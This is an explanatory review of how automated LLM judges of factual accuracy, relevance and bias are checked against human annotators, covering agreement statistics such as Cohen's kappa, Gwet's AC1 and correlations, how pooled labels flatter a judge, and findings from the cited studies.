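# Agreement between human annotators and automated judges of factual accuracy, relevance and bias

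## What an automated judge does and how people check it

An automated judge is a language model that grades the output of another language model. Developers and researchers use judges when no simple program can check an answer, as with a summary or a reply to an open question, and paying people to read every answer would cost too much. The judge may grade factual accuracy, relevance, bias or some other property. Its prompt and settings count as part of the judge, along with the model, because changing any of these can change the grades. Researchers test whether the grades can be trusted by having people label a collection of outputs, called an annotated set, and counting how often the judge gives the same labels.

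### One grading from start to finish

Take an invented case. A customer asks a pharmacy's chatbot, "Can I take these ibuprofen tablets on an empty stomach?" The chatbot's software finds a passage in the medicine's leaflet: "Take the tablets with or after food. Do not take more than three tablets in 24 hours. Store below 25 °C." The chatbot then produces three sentences:

1. Take the tablets with or after food.
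2. Ibuprofen can irritate the stomach, because it lowers the level of the prostaglandins that protect the stomach lining.
3. Store the tablets below 25 °C.

To grade this output, a program assembles a second prompt, this time for the judge. *Averaging Bias* (2026), a study of how people annotate summaries, includes one that would work here with only small changes. It opens with a role (a strict evaluator), followed by the source document and a single sentence to check. The rule is to accept the sentence only if the source directly supports, or trivially entails, every factual claim in it. Under the guidelines for edge cases, paraphrase is fine, an empty connective like "In summary" passes, and a doubtful sentence fails. The prompt ends with the reply format, a single line containing 1 for faithful or 0 for not. A judge that followed these instructions would return 1, 0 and 1 for the three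 leaflet sentences.

The program reads the digit and stores it. It can't use a reply that breaks the format, so *SciIntBench* (2026), a test of whether models respect research-integrity norms, checks how many of each judge's replies a program can parse before comparing the judges.

Some judges work from a reference answer instead of a source passage. In *Judging the Judges*, Thakur, Choudhary and colleagues (2024) gave judges 400 trivia questions with lists of accepted short answers, and had them reply with one word, "correct" or "incorrect". They based the judges' prompt on the guidelines they had written for human annotators. A reference can make a judge much more accurate. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) had OpenAI's GPT-4 grade answers to ten maths questions, and it accepted a wrong answer in 14 of 20 trials. When the prompt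 included a reference solution, which GPT-4 had written itself in a separate step, the count fell to 3. GPT-4 could often solve the problem on its own, but made mistakes when it was shown another model's wrong solution.

### Scores, labels and comparisons

The leaflet grading is single-output grading, in which the judge receives one output and returns one verdict. In pairwise comparison, the judge receives two outputs for the same question and picks the better one or declares a tie. Zheng and colleagues tried both and point out that the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of models (six models make 15 pairs, sixty make 1,770), while single-output scores can miss small differences and may drift when the judge model changes. Pairwise verdicts also depend on which answer comes first. When GPT-4 compared two very similar answers, swapping their order left its verdict unchanged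 in only 65% of cases, so the team ran every comparison in both orders and counted a win only when the same answer won twice.

Single-output scores and pairwise comparisons can conflict. The survey *LLMs-as-Judges* (2024) gives the example of an output that scores 5 but may not beat one that scores 4 when a judge compares them directly. A more basic problem for factual accuracy is that one of two false answers can still win a pairwise comparison. Measuring what share of a chatbot's answers is false therefore requires single-output verdicts.

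Verdicts can be yes/no labels or points on a graded scale. *Human Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of rating methods, finds that yes/no labels can improve agreement when the two categories are clearly distinct, but that they lose nuance. Graded scales keep the nuance, but raters interpret the points differently. The points also give only an order, so the step from 1 to 2 may not equal the step from 4 to 5.

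Some judges combine the two. *WinSyn* (2026), a system for testing question-answering over company documents, uses a prompt that has the judge split an answer into claims and mark each one as supported, partially supported or unsupported. The score is the number of supported claims plus half the partially supported ones, divided by the total. If each leaflet sentence counts as one claim, the ibuprofen answer would get 2/3. But the judge also has to mark common knowledge as supported, so the answer would get a perfect score if the judge treated the fact about prostaglandins as common knowledge.

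### Truth, groundedness, relevance and bias

All three leaflet sentences are true, but a reader might still want to reject two of them. Factual accuracy is whether a statement is true. Groundedness (many papers write "faithfulness") is whether a given source supports the statement, even if the statement is false. Relevance is whether the statement helps to answer the question. The first sentence has all three properties. The second is true and relevant, since it explains the advice, but it is not grounded because the leaflet doesn't mention prostaglandins. The third is true and comes straight from the leaflet, but it is not relevant because the customer did not ask about storage.

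A sentence can also be grounded but false. If the leaflet misprinted the storage temperature as 52 °C, a chatbot's answer that repeated the error would pass a groundedness check.

Mixing up truth and groundedness is easy, and Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026), in *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, write the difference out formally. Let $a$ be an answer, $R$ the reference, and $c$ any claim in the answer. $R \models c$ means that the reference gives enough evidence for the claim, and $R \models \neg c$ that it contradicts the claim. A value of 1 marks the answer as a hallucination, the usual word for made-up content:

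$$y_{\text{faith}} = 1 \text{ if some } c \text{ has } R \not\models c$$

$$y_{\text{fact}} = 1 \text{ if some } c \text{ has } R \models \neg c, \text{ or is specific and false}$$

The two rules agree on most answers. They disagree when a correct answer adds a true claim that the reference lacks. The second sentence of the ibuprofen answer is such an addition, so $y_{\text{faith}}$ is 1 and $y_{\text{fact}}$ is 0. Under both rules, a single bad claim fails the whole answer, whereas the scoring in *WinSyn* would only take points off.

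Whether an answer should include true information that is missing from the reference depends on how the answer will be used. A pharmacy, for example, may want only information that the manufacturer has approved. *Domain-Grounded Evaluation of LLMs in International Student Knowledge* (2025) describes the same pattern in advice to students, where a model lists the documents a country requires and adds plausible ones that the reference does not mention. Relevance in that study is graded without the evidence, so a speculative answer can score well on relevance if it keeps to the question.

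Bias here means an unjustified slant in the output for or against a person, group or position. Suppose a user asks for the main arguments for and against a cap on rents, and the output gives four arguments in favour and one against. Every sentence is on topic and accurately reports what campaigners argue. The slant shows only in the answer as a whole, so a judge that works sentence by sentence would miss it.

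OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) gives an operational definition of political bias for the company's own models. According to the news site The Decoder, the definition has five parts, including asymmetric coverage like that in the rent answer, and a grader model scores replies from 0 (objective) to 1 (strongly biased). Anthropic grades pairs of responses for even-handedness. Its *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* records a disagreement over what that means. A second grader, GPT-5, sometimes passed a pair in which one response sounded helpful and neutral but did not engage with the request.

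Papers on automated judges also use "bias" for a judge's own errors, such as favoring long answers or the answer shown first. These errors are separate from bias in the output being judged.

### Making an annotated set and checking a judge against it

To build an annotated set, researchers first write guidelines that define the property, list the allowed labels and say how to label borderline cases. Several annotators then label each output independently. Researchers usually combine the labels for each output into one, using a majority vote for yes/no labels and the median or mean for scores. For *SciIntBench*, three annotators labelled 1,000 responses, 200 for each of five ways of framing a request, using the same rubric as the judges. All three gave the same label to 88.3% of the responses. For the rest, the majority label hides a disagreement that researchers must decide how to handle.

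Researchers often fail to give people and the judge the same rubric. Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues (2025), in *Neither Valid nor Reliable?*, looked at how studies use SummEval, a popular set of human-rated summaries. The original annotators rated five summaries side by side on a scale from 1 to 5. Later studies had judges grade the summaries singly or in pairs, on scales such as 1 to 3 or 1 to 100, and sometimes with a different definition of fluency or none. If the judge's scores then differ from the human ratings, the cause could just as well be the changed task as the judge.

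Annotators are expensive, so teams limit how many people label each answer. Thakur and colleagues had three people label 1,200 answers, found that each matched the majority about 98.5% of the time, and used one person per answer after that. Valjakka and colleagues had one annotator label all 900 of their question–answer pairs and a second label 300 of them as a check. Their annotators first compared each answer with the reference, and could consult outside sources if that did not settle a claim. Both studies used mostly short factual questions, for which one careful person is a reasonable substitute for a panel, but relying on one person would be harder to defend for judgments of bias.

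Once the labels are collected, checking the judge only requires counting. The table shows a made-up example of 200 outputs, with "acceptable" as the positive label.

| | People accept | People reject |
|---|---|---|
| Judge accepts | 152 | 14 |
| Judge rejects | 8 | 26 |
| Total | 160 | 40 |

The fault rate is the share of outputs that people reject, here 40 of 200, or 20%. Sensitivity is the share of outputs accepted by people that the judge also accepts: 152 of 160, or 95%. Specificity is the share of outputs rejected by people that the judge also rejects: 26 of 40, or 65%. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, define the last two as probabilities. With $Z$ for the human label, $\hat{Z}$ for the judge's, and 1 for "correct",

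$$q_1 = \Pr(\hat{Z}=1 \mid Z=1), \qquad q_0 = \Pr(\hat{Z}=0 \mid Z=0).$$

They treat the human label as the truth, assuming that annotators agree or that some fixed rule has settled their differences.

Percent agreement, the share of items with matching labels, is 178 of 200, or 89%, but the judge still accepted more than a third of the bad outputs. A judge that accepted everything would reach 80% agreement on this set with a specificity of zero. Coefficients such as Cohen's kappa are designed to discount this kind of agreement.

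Some papers treat the fault as the positive label. For Valjakka and colleagues, a "false positive" is a good answer that the judge calls a hallucination, which counts against sensitivity in the table above. Readers comparing figures have to check which label is positive in each paper, since getting it wrong swaps the two error rates.

The fault rate matters because it varies so much. In the same study, three small models had a fault rate of 30.3% on trivia questions and 72.3% on questions that require combining several facts. A low fault rate also makes specificity harder to measure with an annotated set. If people reject only 5% of 200 outputs, specificity is calculated from only ten items, and each one the judge gets wrong lowers it by ten percentage points.

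### Reliability, validity and how agreement became the test

Grades are reliable if the same output gets the same grade from another rater, or from the same rater on another day. They are valid if they measure the property they are named after. A judge's grades can be reliable without being valid, for instance if it always prefers the longer answer. *A Contradiction Judge Counted Reported Teammate Errors as Hallucinations* (2026) reports a case in which a judge was meant to count false assertions by AI agents working in a team, but flagged any statement incompatible with the facts, including an agent's report of another agent's mistake. The labels of three capable judges reproduced the error when scored the same way, so comparing those judges with one another would not have revealed it. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, measured the gap between reliability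 and validity directly by editing scientific claims and regrading them with seven judges. Verdicts stayed the same in 94.5% of cases where the edit did not affect the correct verdict, but changed in only 31.9% of cases where they should have.

To check that an automated judge is valid and not just consistent, researchers usually compare its judgments with people's. Chehbouni and colleagues trace this practice to convergent validity, the social science idea that a new measure is more credible if it correlates with an established one. Human ratings were the established measure for generated text. Older automatic metrics, such as BLEU and ROUGE, score overlap in wording with a reference text, which works badly when a question has many good answers.

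The 2023 study by Zheng and colleagues did the most to spread the practice. They wrote MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-part questions in eight categories from writing to maths, and collected answers from six models. Fifty-eight people, mostly graduate students, cast about 3,000 votes on which of two answers was better. Leaving out ties, GPT-4 agreed with a human voter 85% of the time on the first part of the questions, and two human voters agreed with each other 81% of the time. The comparison made GPT-4's figure persuasive, because it suggested that replacing one human voter with GPT-4 would not lower agreement. With ties included, the figures drop to 66% and 63%, and on the second part of the questions two humans agreed slightly more often than GPT-4 and a human did, by one percentage point.

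This comparison is now official advice in NAAIMES's *Best Practice* (2026), which tells evaluators to validate a judge against human judgements on a representative sample. NAAIMES is an international network for AI measurement whose members include the United States, the European Union and Japan.

But later work has used the MT-Bench result more broadly than it supports. Agreement between GPT-4 and the voters ran from about 70% for closely matched models to nearly 100% for models that differed widely in quality, so the overall figure depends on which models were compared. Chen and colleagues found that a predictor using only the surface form of the two answers could reproduce 67.4% of the human votes. This doesn't prove that GPT-4 relied on surface form, since better models may also write in a recognisable style, but it means that less of the 85% agreement can be explained only by reading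 the content. The prompt also combined helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and detail into a single verdict, a limitation that Zheng and colleagues acknowledge, so the 85% measures agreement on overall preference, with no separate figure for accuracy or relevance.

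## Agreement statistics and how they are calculated

In the made-up set of 200 outputs, percent agreement was 89%, but a judge that accepted every output would have reached 80%. Two raters who both accept most outputs will often match even if neither has read them, and chance-corrected coefficients are designed to correct for such matches. Correlation coefficients, which are common for graded scores, instead measure whether two sets of scores rise and fall together.

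### Correcting for chance

The usual correction is Cohen's kappa, which dates from 1960:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is percent agreement written as a proportion, and $p_e$ is the agreement to expect from two raters who label independently of each other but keep their own label frequencies. If people accept a share $a$ of the outputs and the judge accepts a share $b$, then

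$$p_e = ab + (1-a)(1-b).$$

In the set of 200, people accepted 80% and the judge accepted 83%, so $p_e$ is 0.80 × 0.83 + 0.20 × 0.17, or 0.698. Kappa is then (0.89 − 0.698) / (1 − 0.698), or 0.64. Kappa is 1 when every label matches and negative when raters match less often than independent raters would. The judge that accepts everything gets 0, because its observed and expected agreement are both 80%.

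Scott's pi has the same form, but its $p_e$ comes from the average of the two raters' label frequencies. It also comes to 0.64 here. Thakur and colleagues used pi in their study of trivia answers and found that it separated good judges from poor ones much better than percent agreement did. A judge could agree with people on more than 90% of answers and still score a model more than ten points higher or lower than people did. When pi was above 0.80, the scores differed by at most about five points.

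### Two sets with 90% agreement

Kappa depends heavily on how often each label occurs. Take two invented sets of 100 answers, each with five disagreements in either direction.

| | Balanced set | Rare-fault set |
|---|---|---|
| Both accept | 45 | 90 |
| Both reject | 45 | 0 |
| Only the judge accepts | 5 | 5 |
| Only people accept | 5 | 5 |
| Percent agreement | 90% | 90% |
| Expected agreement ($p_e$) | 0.50 | 0.905 |
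| Cohen's kappa | 0.80 | −0.05 |
| Gwet's AC1 | 0.80 | 0.89 |

In the balanced set, each rater accepts half the answers, so independent raters would agree half the time, and the observed 90% is far above that. In the rare-fault set, each rater accepts 95 of the 100 answers. Independent raters with the same acceptance rates would agree on 0.95² + 0.05², or 90.5%, of the answers, slightly more than the 90% agreement between the judge and the human annotators.

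The rare-fault counts are one of 14 scenarios that Shankar and Bangdiwala (2014) used to compare agreement coefficients in *Observer agreement paradoxes in 2x2 tables*. Feinstein and Cicchetti described the "paradox" of high agreement with a low kappa in 1990.

It also turns up in real labels. Liu, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Statistically Significant Results On Biases and Errors of LLMs*, had small language models label medical answers for whether they suggested lab tests or a specialist. Qwen gave the same label as Llama 96.22% of the time and the same label as Olmo 96.24% of the time. Kappa was 0.000 for Qwen and Llama, and 0.375 for Qwen and Olmo. Nearly every answer got a "no" from all the models, so percent agreement was bound to be high, and it couldn't show whether two models had picked out the same few answers for a "yes". (This was a comparison of models with one another, without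 human labels.)

AC1 handles the rare-fault set very differently. Gwet (2008), in *Computing inter-rater reliability and its variance in the presence of high agreement*, proposed it as a more stable alternative to kappa. It replaces $p_e$ with another estimate of chance agreement. For yes/no labels,

$$\text{AC1} = \frac{p_o - p_\gamma}{1 - p_\gamma}, \qquad p_\gamma = 2\pi(1-\pi), \qquad \pi = \frac{a+b}{2}.$$

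Gwet assumes that raters are sure of some items and guess at random on the rest. Only guesses can produce a chance match, and they do so half the time. The share of guessed items can't be observed, so Gwet approximates it by $4\pi(1-\pi)$, which is 1 when the labels split evenly and near 0 when almost all of them are the same. Chance agreement, $p_\gamma$, is half that share. In the rare-fault set, $p_\gamma$ is 2 × 0.95 × 0.05, or 0.095, and AC1 is (0.90 − 0.095) / (1 − 0.095), or 0.89.

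Kappa and AC1 give different results on lopsided labels because they are based on opposite interpretations of the imbalance. If raters accept 95% of items, kappa counts many of their matches as expected by chance, while AC1 counts the high acceptance rate as evidence that the raters were not guessing.

### Is kappa too harsh, or AC1 too generous?

Kappa can look unreasonable when nearly all the labels are the same. In *ragR* (Rehman, Lu and colleagues, 2026), two people checked whether passages from *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland* supported each of 30 statements. One person accepted all 30 and the other rejected one. They agreed on 29 of the 30 statements, but their kappa was 0. If neither had rejected anything, kappa would have been undefined, because the formula would divide zero by zero. With so few rejections, changing one label can change kappa a lot, while AC1 stays close to percent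 agreement.

Vach and Gerke (2023), in *Gwet's AC1 is not a substitute for Cohen's kappa*, argue against AC1 because its term for chance agreement, $2\pi(1-\pi)$, is the probability that two independent raters with the same acceptance rate will *disagree*. As labels become more lopsided, chance agreement becomes more likely, but AC1 rises for the same percent agreement. It can approach 1 for two raters whose labels have no association. In their example, two raters each accept 90% of the items and never reject the same item. They agree on 80% of items, the lowest figure possible with those acceptance rates. Kappa is −0.11 and AC1 is 0.76.

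The judge that accepts everything in the set of 200 also gets an AC1 of 0.76. In another of Shankar and Bangdiwala's scenarios, five of the 90 joint acceptances in the rare-fault set become joint rejections, so the judge catches five of ten faults instead of none of five. Kappa rises from −0.05 to 0.44, while AC1 falls from 0.89 to 0.88.

This is the more serious objection when checking a judge, because people run judges largely to find bad outputs, and a coefficient that barely changes when the judge starts finding them is the wrong one to rely on. Kappa's main weakness on such sets is imprecision, because only five answers in the rare-fault set show how well the judge spots faults. Labelling more bad outputs can fix that, which no change of formula can do.

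Cicchetti and Feinstein suggested giving two figures, one for each label. With $A$ joint acceptances, $R$ joint rejections and $D$ disagreements in total,

$$p_{\text{pos}} = \frac{2A}{2A + D}, \qquad p_{\text{neg}} = \frac{2R}{2R + D}.$$

Both are 0.90 in the balanced set. In the rare-fault set they are 0.95 and 0, which shows that the judge failed on the faulty items. Sensitivity and specificity give similar information when the human labels serve as the standard.

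The *ragR* paper includes a real example similar to the rare-fault set. ragR is a software package for building and evaluating systems that answer questions from documents. Its judge, OpenAI's GPT-4o mini, and two annotators each marked the same 175 statements, taken from answers about a policy brief on social media, as supported or not supported by the passages the system had retrieved.

| 175 statements, groundedness | Percent agreement | Kappa | AC1 |
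|---|---|---|---|
| Annotator with annotator | 95.4% | 0.615 | 0.948 |
| Judge with annotators (average) | 93.1% | −0.010 | 0.926 |

Rehman and colleagues describe the judge's agreement here as very strong and attribute its low kappa to the rarity of unsupported statements. Rarity alone doesn't explain the low kappa, because the two annotators reached 0.615 on the same 175 statements. Only one set of counts fits the published figures: one annotator rejected 15 statements, the other rejected 7 of those 15, and the judge rejected only one, which both annotators had accepted. The judge therefore missed every statement that either annotator thought unsupported, a failure that is reflected in kappa but not in AC1.

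Percent agreement and kappa can both be high even when faults are rare. On the same document, the judge also assessed context recall by marking whether the retrieved passages supported each of 38 statements in the reference answers. Percent agreement was 98.7% and kappa was 0.827, because the judge mostly rejected the same statements as the annotators.

### Graded scores

With graded scores, researchers must also decide how much credit to give scores that are close but not identical. Suppose people and a judge score five answers on a scale from 1 to 5, and the judge always scores one point lower than the people do.

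| Answer | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Judge | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 |

They never give the same score, so percent agreement is 0%. Ordinary kappa treats a miss by one point like a miss by four, and comes to −0.25. Weighted kappa gives partial credit. If $p_{jk}$ is the share of items that people score $j$ and the judge scores $k$, and $p_{j\cdot}$ and $p_{\cdot k}$ are their separate score frequencies, then

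$$\kappa_w = \frac{\sum w_{jk}\,p_{jk} - \sum w_{jk}\,p_{j\cdot}\,p_{\cdot k}}{1 - \sum w_{jk}\,p_{j\cdot}\,p_{\cdot k}}, \qquad w_{jk} = 1 - \frac{|j-k|}{q-1},$$

where $q$ is the number of points on the scale. These are linear weights. On a five-point scale a miss by one point earns 0.75, and a miss by four earns nothing. The harsh judge then gets 0.29. Quadratic weights square the distance, so small misses cost less, and they give 0.68 for the same ten scores. A paper that reports "weighted kappa" without naming the weights has left out something important. Gwet's coefficient has a weighted version too, AC2.

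Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

$D_o$ is the average distance between scores given to the same item, and $D_e$ is the average distance between any two scores in the whole pool. For plain categories the distance is 0 or 1, and with two raters alpha is then almost identical to Scott's pi. For graded scores the distance can be the squared difference. In the example $D_o$ is 1 and $D_e$ is about 2.87, so alpha is 0.65. Researchers often use alpha for human annotators because it works with any number of raters and doesn't require every rater to label every item.

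The three common correlation coefficients all give the harsh judge a perfect 1. Pearson's $r$ measures how closely the scores follow a straight line. If $u_i$ is the people's score for answer $i$ minus their average score, and $v_i$ is the same difference for the judge, then

$$r = \frac{\sum u_i v_i}{\sqrt{\sum u_i^2}\,\sqrt{\sum v_i^2}}.$$

The formula subtracts each rater's own average before comparing anything. The people's average is 3.6 and the judge's is 2.6, and once those are gone the two rows are identical. Spearman's $\rho$ is Pearson's $r$ calculated on ranks, so it needs only the same order, not a straight line. Kendall's $\tau$ compares answers two at a time. In the version that allows for ties,

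$$\tau_b = \frac{C - D}{\sqrt{(C + D + T_x)(C + D + T_y)}},$$

where $C$ counts the pairs that both raters put in the same order, $D$ the pairs they put in opposite orders, and $T_x$ and $T_y$ the pairs that only one of them ties. The five answers form ten pairs. Both raters tie C with D, and they order the other nine the same way, so $\tau_b$ is 9/9.

Whether the missing point matters depends on what the scores are for. A judge that scores every model too low by the same amount doesn't change their ranking. Thakur and colleagues found two graders that came close to this: the small model Mistral 7B and a simple program that looked for the reference answer inside the reply. Scott's pi between these graders and people was only 0.66 and 0.64, but their rankings of nine models had Spearman correlations of 0.98 and 0.99 with the human ranking. However, the same low scoring makes an estimate of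 the share of answers that are good enough too low. With a pass mark of 4, people would pass three of the five invented answers and the judge would pass one.

Comparing average scores can overstate agreement, because differences in opposite directions cancel out. In *Unjamming Deferrals*, Farinas, Garcia and colleagues (2026) tested a chatbot that answers students' questions about postponing exams. Three people and a GPT-5.4 judge scored its answers from 0 to 2. For groundedness, the judge's average of 1.667 was 0.035 higher than the human average of 1.632. The paper calls them "closely aligned", but the judge's score matched the human median on only 28 of 39 answers, and linearly weighted kappa was 0.400. Averages that high also mean that most scores were 2s, so more agreement would be expected by chance. For correctness, the judge's average was 0.202 higher than the human average, and kappa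 was 0.144.

The same study shows how much the treatment of near misses matters. For correctness, agreement among the three human raters was 0.687 by Krippendorff's alpha with ordered scores, but 0.519 by Fleiss' kappa, which extends Scott's pi to more than two raters and ignores the order of the scores. The raters had often split between 1 and 2, and only alpha treats a split between close scores as a smaller disagreement.

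### Correlation between prompts and within them

A correlation over a whole annotated set can also be high when the judge misranks answers to the same prompt. Most sets contain several answers to each of many prompts, and some prompts are harder than others, so the correlation partly reflects differences in difficulty. Suppose people give two answers to an easy prompt 9 and 8, and two answers to a hard prompt 3 and 2, while the judge gives them 8 and 9, then 2 and 3. Pearson's $r$ over all four answers is 0.95, even though for both prompts the judge preferred the answer that people scored lower.

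To separate the two effects, Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, splits every score into the average for its prompt and what is left over. With $S$ for the judge's scores, $O$ for the reference scores and $X$ for the prompt, the covariance, which is the top half of Pearson's formula up to a constant, has two parts:

$$\text{Cov}(S,O) = \text{Cov}\big(E[S \mid X],\, E[O \mid X]\big) + E\big[\text{Cov}(S,O \mid X)\big]$$

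The first term on the right is large if answers to the same prompts tend to get low scores from both the judge and the reference. Only the second term depends on how well the judge distinguishes better from worse answers to the same prompt.

Landesberg measured correlation both overall and within prompts, using 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots, with four answers to each. A GPT-5 judge scored every answer from 0 to 100. Its scores had a correlation of 0.47 with the reference scores overall, but only 0.27 within prompts. Differences between prompts made up 74% of the variance in the judge's scores and 81% of the variance in the reference scores, so the within-prompt term contributes only about 0.06 of the 0.47. The reference scores came with the data and were not new human ratings, so the exact figures are of little use for judging agreement with people,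 but the arithmetic is the same for any source of reference scores.

Using the judge's scores to choose which of four answers to keep captured only 21% of the improvement that perfect choices would have brought over random ones. This was partly because the judge used only about 20 different scores, and gave two answers to the same prompt an identical score about two-thirds of the time. In a separate test with pairs of answers, asking the same judge directly which answer was better raised the captured improvement from 21% to 61%, so the judge could detect many differences that its scores didn't reflect.

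A correlation computed over the whole set is useful for finding which questions a chatbot answers badly. The correlation within each prompt is the relevant one for choosing between answers, but papers seldom report it.

### Exact match, kappa and repeatability in 21 judges

Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, compared several of these statistics on a large scale. They ran 21 judges from nine providers and collected about 541,000 judgments. The judges worked on three existing annotated sets, all of them pairwise:

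- MT-Bench, with 2,391 comparisons that people had labelled as a win for either answer or a tie;
- JudgeBench, with 350 items where one answer is objectively correct;
- RewardBench, with 2,981 pairs of a chosen and a rejected answer.

They set the temperature, which controls randomness in a model's output, to 0. For models that normally reason before replying, they switched the reasoning off or kept it short, so the results may not hold for judges that reason first.

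Their main finding is a gap between exact match and kappa. Exact match is percent agreement calculated without the items that people labelled as ties. On MT-Bench it exceeded kappa by 34 to 41 percentage points for every judge. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest kappa, 0.511, and an exact match of 84.9%. The average gap was about 24 points on JudgeBench and 10 on RewardBench.

Norman and colleagues attribute the gap to chance agreement, and argue that it is largest on MT-Bench because the labels there are evenly spread. Neither explanation accounts for the gap on MT-Bench. An even spread lowers expected agreement, as the balanced set above shows. With three equally common labels, expected agreement is about 1/3, so an agreement of 85% would give a kappa of about 0.78, far above the values Norman and colleagues report. The rest of the gap seems to come from ties, which exact match leaves out and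 kappa apparently includes. Zheng and colleagues' older figures for GPT-4 on MT-Bench fit this well. Agreement was 85% without ties and 66% with them, and 66% agreement on three equally common labels gives a kappa of 0.49. By these figures, about half of the gap comes from dropping ties and half from correcting for chance.

RewardBench has two evenly spread labels and no ties, so kappa is $2p_o - 1$. The gap between percent agreement and kappa is therefore $1 - p_o$, the share of items on which the judge and the label disagree. That share averaged about 9% across the judges, close to the reported gap. The size of the gap depends on the number of labels, how often each occurs and which items a paper leaves out, so it does not measure how misleading percent agreement is in general.

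Norman and colleagues also measured repeatability by giving 17 of the judges the same items three to five times and calculating Krippendorff's alpha across the runs. Repeatability was almost always high, as expected at temperature 0. On JudgeBench, alpha ranged from 0.84 to 0.98, while the same judges' kappa with the correct labels ranged from 0.28 to 0.88.

Qwen 3 8B, a small model from Alibaba, had the highest repeatability on MT-Bench, at 0.992, but also the strongest preference for one position. Every pair was shown in both orders, so a neutral judge would pick each position half the time. Qwen picked one of them about 69% of the time. Repeating a pair in the same order can't reveal this preference because it affects each run the same way. A judge can also be highly repeatable without a strong position preference, as with Gemini 3.1 Pro, which scored 0.977 and rarely changed its verdict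 when the order changed. Repeatability shows how much of a judge's disagreement with people is random noise. These judges had little such noise, so averaging several runs would not bring them much closer to the human labels.

### Words for numbers

Many papers describe a coefficient with a word such as "substantial". Most of these words come from a 1977 article by Landis and Koch, who proposed them for kappa. Altman published a variant in 1991, and *Assessing agreement using Cohen's kappa* shows the two side by side.

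Landis and Koch call a positive kappa of up to 0.20 "slight", up to 0.40 "fair", up to 0.60 "moderate", up to 0.80 "substantial", and anything higher "almost perfect". Altman keeps the same cut-offs but calls the lowest band "poor" and the top two "good" and "very good".

Landis and Koch offered the bands as a guideline, and acknowledged that they were arbitrary, as *Homogeneity score test of AC1 statistics and estimation of common AC1* notes. Small differences near a boundary can change the word without meaning anything. Farinas and colleagues tested two versions of their chatbot and got groundedness kappas of 0.400 and 0.389. They call the first "moderate" and the second "fair", while also saying that the two are effectively the same. (By the bands above, both are "fair".)

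Labels such as "substantial" mislead more when researchers apply them to a coefficient other than kappa. According to Vach and Gerke, *A comparison of Cohen's Kappa and Gwet's AC1* (Wongpakaran et al., 2013), a study of psychiatric diagnoses that Gwet co-wrote, was the first paper to do this with AC1, and many have followed. Since AC1 is usually higher than kappa, often by a lot, switching to it can earn the same results a better label. The judge in the set of 200 outputs has "substantial" agreement by kappa, at 0.64, and "almost perfect" agreement by AC1, at 0.84. The judge in the rare-fault set, which missed every fault, also has "almost perfect" agreement by AC1.

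Even for kappa, a band doesn't show whether a judge is good enough, because that depends on the consequences of its mistakes. The judge with "substantial" agreement accepted 14 of the 40 outputs that people rejected. A developer comparing two drafts of a recipe chatbot might accept that error rate, but a pharmacy checking advice about medicines could not.

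## Comparing the judge with human disagreement

People often disagree about the same output, so no judge can match all of them. Researchers therefore compare how often the judge agrees with people and how often people agree with each other. In a typical 2026 check of a factuality judge, the judge gave the same label as one annotator on 76.5% of items and as the other on 77.0%, while the two annotators agreed with each other on only 73.0%. On MT-Bench, GPT-4 agreed with people 85% of the time, and people agreed with each other 81% of the time. Both results support the claim that the judge agrees with people at least as well as people agree with each other.

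Both comparisons are fair in that they set one rater against another, but the judge can still make mistakes that neither annotator would make. In the factuality check, the annotators disagreed on 27% of items, and only on those could the judge match exactly one of them. Since it agreed with one annotator on 76.5% of items and the other on 77.0%, it must have matched both on at least 63.25% and neither on at least 9.75%. A third person who matched each annotator 73% of the time would match neither on at least 13.5%, so the judge may still be more consistent than a human rater. Its higher agreement could also be due to chance, since the difference would amount to seven or eight labels on a set of 200 items.

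Many papers make a less fair comparison. They compare the judge with a pooled label, but people with one another.

### How pooling flatters a judge

Suppose every output has a prevailing view, either yes or no, and each annotator independently gives that view 80% of the time. Two annotators agree when both give it or both miss it:

$$0.8^2 + 0.2^2 = 0.68$$

The majority of three annotators is more reliable than any one of them. It gives the prevailing view when all three do or when exactly two do:

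$$0.8^3 + 3 \times 0.8^2 \times 0.2 = 0.896$$

Now add a judge that is exactly as noisy as one annotator. It agrees with the majority when both are right or both are wrong:

$$0.8 \times 0.896 + 0.2 \times 0.104 \approx 0.74$$

A judge that is no better than any of the annotators can still match the majority label more often than two people agree with each other, because the majority label is less noisy than one person's. For example, a paper could truthfully report that such a judge matched the majority label on 74% of items, while two people agreed on only 68%. Even a judge that gave the prevailing view 73% of the time, less often than every annotator, would match the majority label on 68% of items, as often as two people agree.

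The opposite mistake is to compare each annotator with a majority that includes their own vote. In this example, that raises the human agreement figure to 84%.

| Comparison in the invented example | Agreement |
|---|---|
| One annotator with another | 68% |
| Judge with the majority of three annotators | 74% |
| One annotator with the majority of three others | 74% |
| One annotator with a majority of three that includes their own label | 84% |

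The fair comparison is between the second and third rows. Real annotators tend to make mistakes on the same difficult items, so the majority is less reliable than this arithmetic suggests, and the judge's false advantage is smaller.

### Giving people the same target

The third row of the table is a held-out human baseline. Researchers remove one annotator, pool the labels of the others, and measure how well that annotator agrees with the pooled labels. They repeat this for every annotator and compare the judge with the combined figure.

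*When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) applies this baseline to three annotated sets from software engineering, using the judge that each original study had found best. In the first set, three people rated each of 1,163 code summaries from 1 to 5. In the second, six people rated each of 400 commit messages (programmers' short descriptions of changes to a program) from 0 to 4. In the third, nine students rated the readability of 124 pieces of code from 1 to 5.

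The researchers who collected the commit-message ratings made the less fair comparison. They correlated GPT-4's scores with the average of six people's ratings, found that correlation close to the correlations between pairs of people, and took this as evidence that GPT-4 performed comparably to a person.

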